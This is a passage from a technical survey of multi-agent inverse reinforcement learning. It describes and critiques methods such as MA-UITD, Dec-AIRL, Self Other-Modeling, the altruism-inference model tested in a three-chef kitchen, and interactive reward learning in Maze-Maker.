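It assumes that an agent's reward depends only on the state it arrives in, and writes this reward as Φ(s′)·w. The features Φ come from a network that all agents share, while each agent has its own list of weights w. Each agent also has a network that estimates the *successor features* Ψ̄(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action a, averaged over its prediction of what the others will do. The averaged Q-value is then Ψ̄(s, a)·w. In the two-target room, one feature might be 1 when both agents reach A and 0 otherwise. If blue walks straight to A, red's successor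 feature for a step toward A is 0.9. With a weight of 10, the Q-value is 9, as before.

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the successor features and the weights so that recorded actions have higher Q-values than alternatives. For continuous actions, such as a movement in any direction, the alternatives are actions the same agent took at other moments. The second step makes the successor features consistent over time, so that

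Ψ̄(s, a) ≈ Φ(s′) + γΨ̄(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action. The record itself supplies the averages over the partner's behaviour, so the method needs no model of the partner or the environment.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on held-out data from games with discrete actions. In Simple Spread, two agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep another agent from a landmark. The study's version of Gems ends when the agents collect a purple gem together. Each table cell gives the learned policy's return, followed by the Pearson correlation between the inferred and true rewards.

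| Task | Expert return | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −21.6 | −22.1, 0.64 | −28.1, −0.14 | −21.8, 0.94 |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.72 | −0.04, 0.18 | 0.47, 0.08 | 0.59, 0.56 |
| Simple Push, other agent | −7.23 | −7.89, 0.58 | −7.44, 0.00 | −7.32, 0.85 |
| Gems | 3.58 | 0.52, 0.23 | 2.59, 0.14 | 2.95, 0.71 |

In Simple Push, MAMQL learned a reward for the second agent that had no correlation with the true one, yet it produced better behaviour than MA-AIRL. In Gems, 51 per cent of the gems its agents collected were purple, close to the experts' 50 per cent, but the correlation between learned and true rewards was only 0.14. MAMQL favours small rewards along the recorded path, which may explain this, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* also found large reward errors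 for both older methods, in a test that the next section describes.

MA-UITD's advantage probably comes largely from its assumption that rewards depend only on the state an agent enters. Potential shaping also depends on the state the agent leaves, so this assumption excludes most shaping. In Simple Spread, the reward network also received the distances between agents and landmarks, which matter for covering the landmarks. All three methods had the same information, but an analyst studying an unfamiliar animal would not know which distances to supply.

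With continuous actions, the correlation was 0.83 in Simple Spread but only 0.34 for the adversary in Simple Push. In Gems, the learned agents earned a return of 3.98, more than the experts' 3.34. Half of the expert data came from fully competitive play, so the higher return suggests the learned agents cooperated more often than the experts did in that data.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. They inferred that leaders cared mostly about their own location, while followers cared more about being close to their partner. Leaders and followers differed significantly in how much they valued closeness at the distance tested (P = 0.026). Zhang and colleagues had no true reward function for comparison and claim only that the rewards they found are compatible with the behaviour.

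The inferred reward is a sum of separate terms for the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. No such sum can exactly express the actual task, which rewards the mice for being in the right zone together. A follower that only wanted the reward, and left the choice of zone to the leader, might therefore appear to value being near its partner for its own sake.

### A robot that cannot see what its partner sees

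The methods so far let each agent's policy depend on the whole state, but some agents can see only part of it. For example, a robot sorting onions opposite a person cannot see the side of the onion that faces the person, so it does not know whether the person has noticed a blemish. *Dec-AIRL* (Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) adapts the discriminator method to such cases. It models the team as a *decentralised Markov decision process*, in which the two agents share one reward and each has a local state, which together make up the full state. During training, a shared network estimates values from the full state, but each agent's policy receives only its own local state. The discriminator learns a reward for the team's joint behaviour.

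They first tested this on a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, using demonstrations from trained agents. To imitate imperfect sensors, they slightly shifted the patient's recorded position during the test. Contact anywhere other than the mouth counted as unwanted. Dec-AIRL averaged 7 unwanted contacts per episode and a total reward of 143.2, close to the expert's 4 and 148.6. MA-AIRL averaged 12 and 108.

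For the sorting task, cameras recorded four pairs of people as each pair sorted ten batches of ten imitation onions, producing about 25,000 joint state-action pairs. Unwanted interactions were moments when both workers reached for the conveyor at once, for example because the robot expected the person to throw an onion away but the person put it back. Over 2,304 states, the best policy from Dec-AIRL led to 27 unwanted interactions, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL, an imitation method.

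Suresh and colleagues also ran the policies on a real robot arm for five sessions with human partners. Both policies had a precision of 0.6, meaning 60 per cent of the onions in the bin were blemished. Dec-AIRL's recall, the share of blemished onions that ended up in the bin, was 0.75, compared with 0.6 for MA-AIRL and 1.0 for two people. In an average batch of ten onions, three blemished ones ended up in the bin under either policy, but recall differed because one was left on the conveyor with Dec-AIRL and two with MA-AIRL.

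All these results measure behaviour. The feeding task had a known reward function, but Suresh and colleagues used it only to score the policies and did not compare it with the one they inferred. The improvement may have come entirely from giving each policy the right inputs. Training local policies on MA-AIRL's inferred reward would help settle this. The reward that Dec-AIRL returns, log D − log(1 − D), is also a problem. It is zero whenever D is 0.5, so perfect imitation would make it zero everywhere.

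### Using oneself as the model

An agent that has to help a partner during a game cannot wait for a large set of recordings, and it does not need a complete reward function if the possible goals are few. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method called Self Other-Modeling, in which the agent infers its partner's goal by finding the goal that would have led the agent itself to act as the partner did.

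The agent's network takes the state, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the partner's goal, and outputs a probability for each action. To infer the partner's goal, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts its estimate of the partner's goal, usually ten times per step, to make the partner's last move more probable. It then uses the updated estimate to choose its own next move. This resembles Bayesian inverse planning with the agent's own policy supplying the action probabilities, but the agent keeps a running estimate of the goal instead of a probability for each possible goal.

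When the agent takes the partner's position, it uses its own true goal as the partner's estimate of that goal, which assumes that the partner already knows it. This is usually false early in a game, so the method can make the same kind of error about beliefs that affected the rescue team.

In the cooperative coin game, two agents move around an 8-by-8 grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent has a goal colour that its partner cannot see, and takes ten moves. Both then receive

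R = n₁² + n₂² − n₃²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of coins the pair collected in the two goal colours, and n₃ is the number in the third colour. A fourth coin in the partner's colour adds 7 to the reward, while a fourth in the third colour takes 7 away.

Raileanu and colleagues checked the inferred goal directly. In about 75 per cent of episodes, the agent settled on its partner's colour and kept it until the end. A guess would be right at most half the time. When the agent identified the goal, it did so within the first five steps in 80 per cent of cases. It earned more reward than the three baselines but less than an agent that knew its partner's colour from the start.

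Two of the baselines predicted the partner's next move correctly about half the time, but they still collected as many coins of the third colour as of the partner's colour. Predicting some of the partner's moves was not enough for them to work out which coins the partner wanted.

An agent cannot use itself as a model of its partner when the partner does something the agent has never learned to do. Raileanu and colleagues examined this in a game with five doors, each of which stays open only while someone stands on its switch. Both agents are rewarded when either reaches its goal, so one has to open the other's door. An agent that had only operated switches would have learned to ignore its own goal. Changing the goal input would then leave its predictions unchanged, so it could not infer its partner's goal from the partner's moves.

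In the experiment, the agents learned both roles, but inference took longer than in the coin game and the advantage over the baselines was smaller. The same weakness would affect an agent whose partner has different abilities or a different kind of reward. If the partner avoids a coin because it dislikes walking near the wall, an agent without that dislike will conclude that the partner does not want coins of that colour. Raileanu and colleagues leave such partners and those the agent has never played with to future work.

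## Three chefs: separating an agent's own reward from its concern for a partner

When one cook passes another a tomato, the first cook may like passing tomatoes or may care about what the second cook wants. Most of the methods described so far infer a single reward function per agent, which mixes the two motives. That can be enough to predict what the same pair will do next, but giving the second cook a more helpful partner requires knowing what that cook wants for itself. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that watching the same agents with different partners can separate the motives, and tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three chefs.

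### The altruism model

In their model, each agent i has an *intrinsic reward* rᵢ(s, aᵢ), which is what it wants for itself, and an *altruism weight* wᵢ. In a group of n agents, it tries to accumulate the *effective reward*

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (wᵢ / (n − 1)) Σ rₖ(s, aₖ),

where the sum runs over the other agents. An agent with a weight of 0 is selfish. One with a positive weight wants the others to do well, and one with a negative weight wants them to do badly.

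With two agents, R₁ = r₁ + w₁r₂ and R₂ = r₂ + w₂r₁. If both weights are 1, both agents maximise r₁ + r₂ and the task is fully cooperative. If both are −1, agent 1 gets r₁ − r₂ and agent 2 gets r₂ − r₁, so the game is zero-sum. With n agents, the zero-sum weight is still −1, but the cooperative weight is n − 1, because the formula averages the other agents' rewards. Other weights usually give a general Markov game.

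A partner's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and the partner's own action. Concern for the partner therefore adds the same amount to the immediate reward of each action the agent could take. It can influence the agent's choice only through later states, so it has no effect on behaviour in a one-step game.

### Why one partner is not enough

Suppose red can pass a tomato or keep it. If red passes it, the partner cooks it on the next turn and the run ends. The partner is blue, and cooking is worth 1 to blue. With γ at 0.9 and an altruism weight of 0.5, passing is worth 0.45 more to red than keeping, so with β at 2 red passes the tomato 71 per cent of the time. A selfish red that got 0.45 from the act of passing would do the same. If p is red's intrinsic reward for passing and w is its weight, the observer learns only that

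p + 0.9w = 0.45.

Now suppose red works with green, to whom cooking is worth only 0.4. The selfish red still passes 71 per cent of the time, but the altruistic red passes only 59 per cent of the time. If the observer sees 59 per cent, the second equation is

p + 0.36w = 0.18.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w = 0.5 and p = 0. If cooking had also been worth 1 to green, the two equations would have been identical and the second partner would have added no information.

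In this example the observer already knew what blue and green wanted. Usually the observer has to infer that too, along with the value of every state. The three-chef kitchen has 3,420 states and five actions per chef. One pair's behaviour gives 34,200 equations with 41,042 unknowns: 34,200 intrinsic rewards, 6,840 state values and two weights. If the three chefs work in all three pairs, their behaviour gives 102,600 equations with only 71,823 unknowns, because each chef keeps the same intrinsic reward and weight in both of its pairs.

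### The identification theorem

Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution if many of the equations are redundant. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider groups of n agents drawn from n + 1, with each group playing a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). They prove that if each agent appears in two groups, and those groups satisfy the rank condition from the stag hunt section, an observer can determine every weight exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. For red, blue and green, this requires all three pairs. Three groups can also be enough when n is larger.

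To see why the theorem works, suppose an observer raises the estimate of red's weight from 0.5 to 1. To keep red's predicted behaviour the same, the observer must also change one of three other things:

- *Red's state values.* The rank condition allows these to change only by a constant, but blue's reward varies from state to state.
- *Red's intrinsic reward.* The observer would have to subtract half of blue's average reward in each state to explain one pair, and half of green's to explain the other. One function cannot do both if those averages differ.
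- *The partners' intrinsic rewards.* Halving these would explain red's behaviour. But blue would then have less reason to prefer one action to another, so the model would predict more random behaviour from blue than the record shows.

The last step works only because the model gives all agents the same β. An altruism weight compares one agent's reward with another's, so the two need a common unit. Suppose blue and green are selfish and their true β is half of red's. An observer who assumes all three are equally consistent will infer that blue's and green's rewards are half their true size and that red's weight is twice its true value. These estimates fit all three pairs perfectly.

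The proof also does not account for two exceptions. If every weight is −1, adding the same amount to everyone's intrinsic reward in some state leaves all the effective rewards unchanged, so no choice of groups can reveal the change. And if blue's and green's intrinsic rewards are both constant, red's concern for them cannot affect its behaviour. The rank condition can still hold then, for example if blue likes to help red and green likes to hinder it. Both exceptions are unusual, although the first is the zero-sum case that the model is meant to cover.

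The observer can also separate the rewards of fully cooperative agents, but only with the third agent. With only red and blue, the observer could add 1 to red's intrinsic reward in some state and subtract 1 from blue's without changing the sum that both maximise. Once green joins, anything added to red's reward must be subtracted from both blue's and green's to preserve the sums for red's two pairs, but this changes the sum for the blue–green pair.

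Villin and Dimitrakakis also state that each reward function has only one QRE. The matching game is a counterexample, but the theorem does not depend on this claim.

### How well the assumptions fit people

The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, but point out that agents without this knowledge would change their behaviour as they learned. Wu and colleagues designed their rescue-team method for that situation. If red gives blue's reward a weight of 0.5 but wrongly thinks that cooking is worth 0.4 to blue instead of 1, red will act as if the weight were 0.2, and the observer will underestimate red's altruism.

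The assumption that an agent gives every partner the same weight is more doubtful. In *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, Qi, Vul and Powell (2025) measured people's weights using the two-person version of the formula. Participants moved a slider that changed two hypothetical payoffs at once. At position x, the participant got a constant minus ax², and the other person got a constant plus 2ax, where a sets the scale. Someone with weight w does best by choosing x = w, so a single choice reveals the weight.

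Thirty participants made these choices for ten people they knew, ranging from family to adversaries. The average weight was 0.86 for the closest person and −0.86 for the most distant. Repeated measurements correlated at 0.86, so noise explains little of this difference. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* describes the same pattern across settings and cultures: people are less willing to give up resources for more socially distant people.

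An observer who assumes that each agent has a single weight for all its partners can therefore misjudge them. If red passes tomatoes to its friend blue but not to its rival green, the observer may conclude that green doesn't care about cooking. Giving each agent a separate weight for each partner would add only three unknowns to the kitchen's 71,823, so the motives might still be separable. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that the single-weight assumption can be relaxed, but their theorem does not cover separate weights. With separate weights, an observer would also have no weight for a partner the agent had never met.

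Relationships can also affect behaviour by changing how uncomfortable a joint action is. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this discomfort, equal to the action's interpersonal risk multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the relationship becomes more intimate. Two coworkers may fetch a knife to divide a burrito, while two friends would take turns biting it, even if the coworkers care just as much about each other's welfare. The altruism model would have to explain this difference by the people's tastes or their concern for each other. In six experiments with 1,554 people, the model with the discomfort penalty captured how observers interpreted such actions.

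People may also care about the gap between their own payoff and their partner's. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, many responses clustered where the slider gave both people the same amount. A chef who has delivered more soups than its partner might start passing tomatoes because it dislikes being ahead, and the altruism model would treat this as kindness. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) separated these motives by asking people to choose between many randomly generated pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person. Most participants put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but they weighted their own about nine times as much. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind.

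Finally, the model assumes that an agent's intrinsic reward depends on its own action but not on its partner's. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this is not a real restriction, because the state can include any interaction between the agents. In the matching game, for instance, the state could record the last pair of actions, and the players would get their reward one turn later. This works, but if each agent has five actions, it could multiply the number of states by 25. The kitchen already had 3,420 states, the most that would fit in the researchers' GPU memory.

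### Two ways to score a candidate reward

Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods for inferring the intrinsic rewards and weights. Both treat β as unknown and give higher probability to candidates that explain the behaviour of every group.

The *direct reward posterior* (DRP) extends Bayesian inverse planning to several groups. It takes the action probabilities from each group's QRE under the candidate reward. Computing these equilibria for every candidate is slow. If a game has several equilibria, the method may also compute one that the agents didn't play and so reject the true reward.

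The *policy-oriented reward posterior* (PORP) avoids computing equilibria by splitting the problem in two. First, it infers each group's policies directly from how often the agents chose each action in each state. It then asks how close those policies are to an equilibrium under each candidate reward R:

P(R | π) ∝ P(R) exp(−c · gap(π, R)).

The gap is zero at an equilibrium, and the constant c controls how strongly the method penalises departures from equilibrium. A candidate has to score well in every group because PORP multiplies the groups' scores together.

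One choice of gap is the *QRE imitation gap* (QIG), which adapts the Nash gap from the stag hunt section to noisy behaviour. It requires computing each agent's best response. The *policy stability gap* (PSG) is quicker to compute:

1. Hold all the inferred policies fixed.
2. Compute each agent's partner-averaged Q-values under the candidate reward.
3. Put these into the Boltzmann formula to get the agent's *soft response*, which is how it would act if it had that reward and expected the others to continue as they are.
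4. In each state, measure how far the agent's inferred policy is from its soft response, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when the two are identical.
5. Add up the divergences over all states, and take the largest total among the agents.

In the tomato example, the selfish candidate with p = 0.45 predicts that red will pass 71 per cent of the time with either partner. This matches red's behaviour with blue, so the gap for that pair is zero. With green, red passed only 59 per cent of the time, which gives a gap of 0.034. If c is 100, that gap makes the selfish candidate about 29 times less probable relative to its prior. The altruistic candidate has a gap of zero for both pairs.

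Neither method can try every candidate, since the three chefs together have 51,300 intrinsic-reward entries. Both start with a random candidate and repeatedly adjust it to improve its score, adding random noise each time. After a warm-up period, the candidates they visit approximate a sample from the posterior distribution.

### Results in random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis first tested the methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. They drew the players from a pool of four agents, giving four possible groups. Each agent's weight was a random number between −5 and 5, and its intrinsic reward was 1 for a random subset of state-action pairs and 0 for the rest.

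Every method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, split among the four groups for the multi-group methods and taken from a single group for the others. The comparison methods were MA-AIRL and MAMQL, the neural-network methods from the previous section. The researchers adapted both to the altruism model and gave them the true β, but did not extend them to several groups.

| Method | Groups | Altruism error | Intrinsic-reward error | Time in seconds |
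|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG | 4 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 384 |
| PORP with QIG | 4 | 0.392 | 0.338 | 684 |
| DRP | 4 | 0.040 | 0.091 | 6,200 |
| PORP with PSG | 1 | 0.352 | 0.474 | 296 |
| PORP with QIG | 1 | 1.431 | 1.003 | 277 |
| DRP | 1 | 0.059 | 0.120 | 900 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 1.526 | 312 |
| MA-AIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 1.555 | 2,917 |

The errors are mean squared errors, rescaled so that random guessing would score 1 on average. If the guesses come from the same range as the true weights, always answering 0 would give an altruism error of 0.5. On that reading, PORP's 0.024 means that its estimates of the weights were typically off by about 0.6. (The paper labels the intrinsic-reward column "×10³", which doesn't fit this scale, so it is safer to compare the methods with each other than to rely on the absolute numbers.)

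With PSG, using four groups instead of one reduced both of PORP's errors to a seventh or less. DRP did surprisingly well with one group, perhaps because of the limits on the rewards. All three Bayesian methods used the fact that intrinsic rewards lie between 0 and 1. If some actions in a state earn 0 and others earn 1, the observer cannot raise or lower all the rewards in that state together without breaking these limits.

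A second set of games had only 16 states, with four players drawn from six agents, which allowed 15 groups. Inference from one group was very inaccurate, but using five groups reduced the errors substantially. Adding more groups had a drawback, because each group then received fewer trajectories. DRP got worse as the number of trajectories increased, possibly because fitting equilibria to larger datasets is harder.

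Villin and Dimitrakakis also found that both DRP and PORP with PSG performed poorly when the prior over rewards was too narrow or too broad. With an almost uniform prior, the methods' estimates of the intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. The theorem describes what an observer could infer from unlimited data, but the prior still mattered with 200,000 recorded steps.

### The kitchen

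In the simplified Overcooked kitchen, two chefs at a time collect tomatoes, cook them and deliver soup. They can help each other by passing ingredients or get in the way by blocking the pot. Chef 1 gets an intrinsic reward of 1 for delivering, chef 3 gets 1 for cooking, and chef 2 is rewarded for both. All three are slightly antisocial, with weights between −0.25 and 0.

Each method received 1,000 trajectories, either all from chefs 1 and 2 or divided among the three pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced chef 1 or chef 2 with an artificial partner. If it replaced chef 1, for example, it maximised

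r̂₁ + w r̂₂,

where r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the inferred intrinsic rewards and w is a weight that the researchers chose, from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued its own true intrinsic reward selfishly. They compared the artificial partner with an ideal one that used the true rewards. *Policy error* is the difference between the two partners' behaviour, and *chef value error* is the difference in how well the remaining chef did with each.

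| Method | Pairs | Altruism error | Intrinsic-reward error | Policy error | Chef value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP with PSG | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying recorded behaviour | 1 | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

Most of PORP's improvement over MAMQL came from learning from several pairs. With one pair, PORP's intrinsic-reward error was 0.225, compared with 0.330 for MAMQL, but its policy error was higher than MAMQL's. Nobody has tested how well MAMQL would do if it could also learn from all three pairs.

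The first two error columns make inference look more accurate than it was. A chef can deliver only when it is carrying soup, standing in the right place and using the "interact" action, so almost all of its reward entries are 0. If 0.5 per cent of the entries were 1 and random guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0 would give an error of 0.015, slightly better than PORP's 0.016. The altruism error has a similar problem. If the random guesses ranged from −5 to 5, PORP's weights were typically off by about 0.26, the width of the whole range of true weights, and always answering 0 would have been more accurate.

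The chef value error is better evidence, because a partner whose inferred rewards were all 0 would act at random whatever weight the researchers chose. With rewards inferred from three pairs, the artificial partner's effect on the remaining chef closely followed that of the ideal partner across the whole range of weights. The artificial partner became helpful when w was high, even though the recorded chefs had all been slightly antisocial.

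It is unclear how consistently those chefs acted. Villin and Dimitrakakis set β at 0.05. Under their formula, an extra reward of 1 would then multiply the odds of choosing an action by only 1.05, so the chefs would act almost at random. But Villin and Dimitrakakis also describe a prior that favours small values of β as assuming confident behaviour, which would make sense only if a larger β meant more random behaviour.

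With MAMQL's inferred rewards, raising w did not make the artificial partner more helpful and sometimes made the remaining chef worse off. Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute this to the failure to separate the chefs' motives. For example, if chef 2 blocks the pot to annoy chef 1, a method may infer that chef 2 likes standing there. A partner trying to help chef 2 would then help block the pot, and neither would get any soup.

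Potential shaping may have added to the problem. Shaping terms normally cancel out over a run, no matter who is acting. But here chef 2's inferred reward can depend only on the state and chef 2's own action, so any shaping in it is averaged over the old partner's actions. When the artificial partner acts differently, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and a weight of 8 makes the error eight times as large.

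## Maze-Maker: choosing actions that reveal a partner's reward

In the three-chef kitchen, the observer needed records of the same chefs working in several groups. An agent inside the task can create this variety itself, because each new policy it adopts gives its partner a new situation to respond to. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies how an agent can learn a shared reward by changing its policy in this way. In the paper's setting, the red agent knows the reward but the blue agent does not, and blue never sees the rewards the pair receives. The reward depends only on the state, and both agents know how their actions change the state.

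In each of a series of episodes, blue commits to a policy, red sees it and chooses its own in response, and both agents follow their policies until the episode ends. This is a Stackelberg game, with blue as leader and red as follower. Once blue has committed, red faces a single-agent problem with fixed dynamics that depend on blue's policy, so blue in effect designs the environment in which red acts. Unlike the demonstrators in the paperclips-and-staples case, red responds as well as it can without trying to teach blue.

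### What one response reveals

Suppose that red responds optimally and that blue sees red's whole policy after each episode. Let r be the list of unknown rewards, one per state, and let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when both agents follow their policies. The list of state values V satisfies V = r + γPV, so

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. Now let P_b be the transition matrix if red took action b everywhere while blue kept to its policy. Red's policy is optimal exactly when switching to b for one turn would not improve on it in any state:

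r + γPV ≥ r + γP_b V.

The immediate rewards cancel because they don't depend on the action. Dividing by γ and substituting for V gives

(P − P_b)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action b.

Blue knows both matrices, so these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and alternative action. Ng and Russell had derived the same condition for one agent. But here blue can change both matrices by changing its policy, which gives it new inequalities about the same rewards.

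### Two settings of the doors

Suppose red starts in a hall with doors to rooms A and B, and stays in any room it enters. Each turn it collects a reward of a in room A, b in room B or h in the hall. If blue opens both doors and red enters A, blue learns that a ≥ b and a ≥ h, but not whether red prefers B or the hall. Red's choice fits both a = 1, b = 0.6, h = 0 and a = 1, b = 0, h = 0.6. Repeating the episode would not help, because red would enter A under either set of rewards. But if blue opens only door B, red enters B under the first set and stays in the hall under the second.

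Blue can also learn how strong red's preference is by making a door unreliable. We can set h to 0 and a to 1, which only fixes the scale, and we take γ to be 0.9. Blue keeps door B open and commits to opening door A at random on one turn in ten. Red has to choose a door before it knows whether A will open. Trying A until it opens is worth 4.74 to red, and entering B is worth 9b. If b is 0.6, red enters B, so blue learns that b is at least 0.53. If blue opens door A on one turn in five instead, trying A is worth 6.43. Red now tries A, so blue learns that b is at most 0.71. Learning this way lowers the pair's expected reward, which would have been 9 if blue had left door A open.

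### A policy that would reveal the whole reward

Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that if blue can induce any transition probabilities it likes, one episode can be enough. Some policy of blue's has an optimal response that fits only the true reward and versions of it that differ by positive scaling and an added constant. (Constant rewards fit too, as they always do.)

The hall and two rooms show how this works. Suppose blue could rewire the building so that red has two buttons. Wherever red is, the first button sends it to A, B or the hall with equal probability. The second button works as follows:

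| Red's location | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 2/15 | 10/15 | 3/15 |
| Room B | 8/15 | 0 | 7/15 |
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, both buttons have an expected next reward of 0.53 in rooms A and B. The first button is better in the hall, so always pressing it is optimal. If red does so, its choice in A implies 3a − 5b + 2h ≥ 0, and its choice in B implies 3a − 5b + 2h ≤ 0. Together they give b = 0.6a + 0.4h, so B's reward is exactly 60 per cent of the way from the hall's reward to A's. Red's choice in the hall then implies a ≥ h, which rules out the reversed ordering.

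The general proof uses the same construction. In a task with N states, the second action offers gambles that are exactly as good as the first action in N − 1 states and worse in the last one. Because of these ties, every reward that fits the behavior must be a rescaled and shifted version of the true one, and the last state determines the sign of the scaling.

The theorem is of limited use because blue would have to know the true reward to design these gambles. It also depends on how red breaks ties. If red pressed the second button in A and the first in B, both choices would imply the same inequality, and blue would learn only that b ≥ 0.6a + 0.4h. With N states, only 2 of the 2^(N−1) ways of picking one action in each tied state determine the reward. Red would avoid this problem by mixing the two actions whenever it was indifferent, because blue could then see every tie.

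Kleine Büning and colleagues use the theorem to check guesses. Blue guesses a reward, adopts the policy designed for it and checks whether red's response is consistent only with that guess. If it is, the guess is right. They state that a right guess will always pass, but a right guess can fail if red breaks ties the wrong way.

Blue can also search for the reward without guessing it exactly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm for an experimenter who can choose any dynamics. The number of experiments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. This is the rate one would expect if each experiment halved the remaining range, much as the unreliable door narrowed the range for b.

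### Why real tasks fall short, and why they may not need to reach it

Few agents have this much control over their partner's environment. The ideal design lets any state lead directly to any other, but someone who opens doors in a building can't move a person instantly from one corner to the opposite one. Some features of a task may also be beyond anyone's control. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, no number of environments can identify the reward. For example, red's actions can't show how much it likes rain if it can't influence the rain.

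Such gaps often don't matter for choosing actions. Rolland and colleagues found that any reward that fits the behaviour in two environments gives optimal behaviour in a third, provided that watching an expert in the third would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. After observing experts under four wind patterns, they learned nothing more about the reward from further experts. They still had not identified the reward, but a policy trained on the inferred reward was optimal under a new wind pattern.

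Blue may need to know even less. If it can open only one of the two doors, it has to know which room is better, but not by how much.

### Learning while cooperating

Kleine Büning and colleagues' main algorithm is for a red that responds optimally. It considers only rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1, which loses nothing because blue can shift and rescale any reward to this form. In each episode:

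1. Blue commits to a policy and observes red's full response.
2. It adds the resulting inequalities to those from earlier episodes.
3. It draws a random list of weights and uses linear programming to find the reward with the highest weighted sum among those that satisfy every inequality. If the result is a constant reward, it draws again.
4. It computes the best joint policy for that reward and commits to its own half of it in the next episode.

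Committing to half of a joint policy is safe when the partner is optimal. If the assumed reward is correct, red's response will be at least as good as the other half of the policy.

Blue acts as if one of the surviving rewards were true, and it learns something when red's response contradicts that reward. It doesn't choose policies for the information they provide. This works if red's behaviour can reveal blue's mistakes, meaning that whenever blue's plan is optimal under a candidate reward but not under the true one, red has an optimal response that would be suboptimal under the candidate. If red also breaks ties at random, blue's average regret, its shortfall from the best achievable value, converges to zero with probability 1. This is because each time blue acts on a candidate that makes its plan suboptimal, there is some chance that red's response eliminates that candidate along with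 all other rewards that imply the same responses, and there are only finitely many such groups of rewards.

The condition can fail even in the hall. Suppose blue can open only one door at a time, and B is best under its current candidate. Blue opens B, and red goes in because B is better than the hall. Red would also go in if B were best, so blue can't rule the candidate out. In another episode, blue tries a candidate under which A is best, and red enters A. Blue never rules out either candidate and keeps switching between them, so the average regret never reaches zero. Blue could tell the candidates apart by opening a random door each turn and watching which one red tries. But this wastes turns under either candidate, so the algorithm never does it.

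### An imperfect partner

If red is Boltzmann-rational, no single action rules out a reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian version, which needs only trajectories. It scores candidate rewards with the Boltzmann formula, using the best Q-values red could achieve given blue's policy in each episode, so it can combine evidence from episodes with different policies. Blue doesn't know β, so it samples both r and β from the posterior and plans with their averages.

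Planning is harder with an imperfect partner. Suppose red chooses between a room worth 3 and a passage that ends at a door to a room worth 1. With no discounting and β = 1, if blue commits to opening the door, red picks the better room 88 per cent of the time and the pair earn 2.76 on average. If blue commits to leaving it locked, red picks the better room 95 per cent of the time and they earn 2.86 on average. But if the pair start in the passage, blue should open the door.

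Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that, for this reason, a policy that is best from every starting state may not exist. Standard planning methods rely on such a policy existing. Their approximate planner keeps two sets of values, one for what blue expects and one for what red expects. The planner did better than committing to half of the optimal joint policy, especially when red made many mistakes. At β = 20, the two approaches performed nearly equally well.

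### Maze-Maker and the random games

In Maze-Maker, the agents move a cart around a 7-by-7 grid to collect three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once collected. The doors between squares are locked. At each step blue unlocks exactly two of the four doors around the cart, and red tries to move the cart in one direction. A move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the cart goes to a random neighbouring square. Because red knows blue's policy in advance, blue in effect chooses a maze. The 49 positions and eight combinations of remaining rewards make 392 states, so one full response from red gives 1,176 inequalities, three per state.

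The researchers also generated random games with 200 states and four actions per agent. In both environments, they set γ to 0.9 and compared the interactive learner with one that inferred the reward only from red's response to blue's initial, random policy.

With an optimal red agent and full information, the linear-programming learner's average regret over five runs was much lower than the comparison method's after a few episodes. The comparison method used a single response, but repeating that response would have added little information.

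The test with an imperfect red is more informative, because both learners kept receiving new trajectories. β was 10, which blue did not know, and episodes ended with probability 0.1 at each step. Over ten runs, further trajectories under the initial policy improved the estimated reward, but trajectories under new policies improved it much more. The new policies were also better suited to the task, so they may have led red past more of the squares that mattered. A third learner that picked a random policy each episode would have shown how much of the gain came from variety alone.

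### Does it matter which dynamics the learner chooses?

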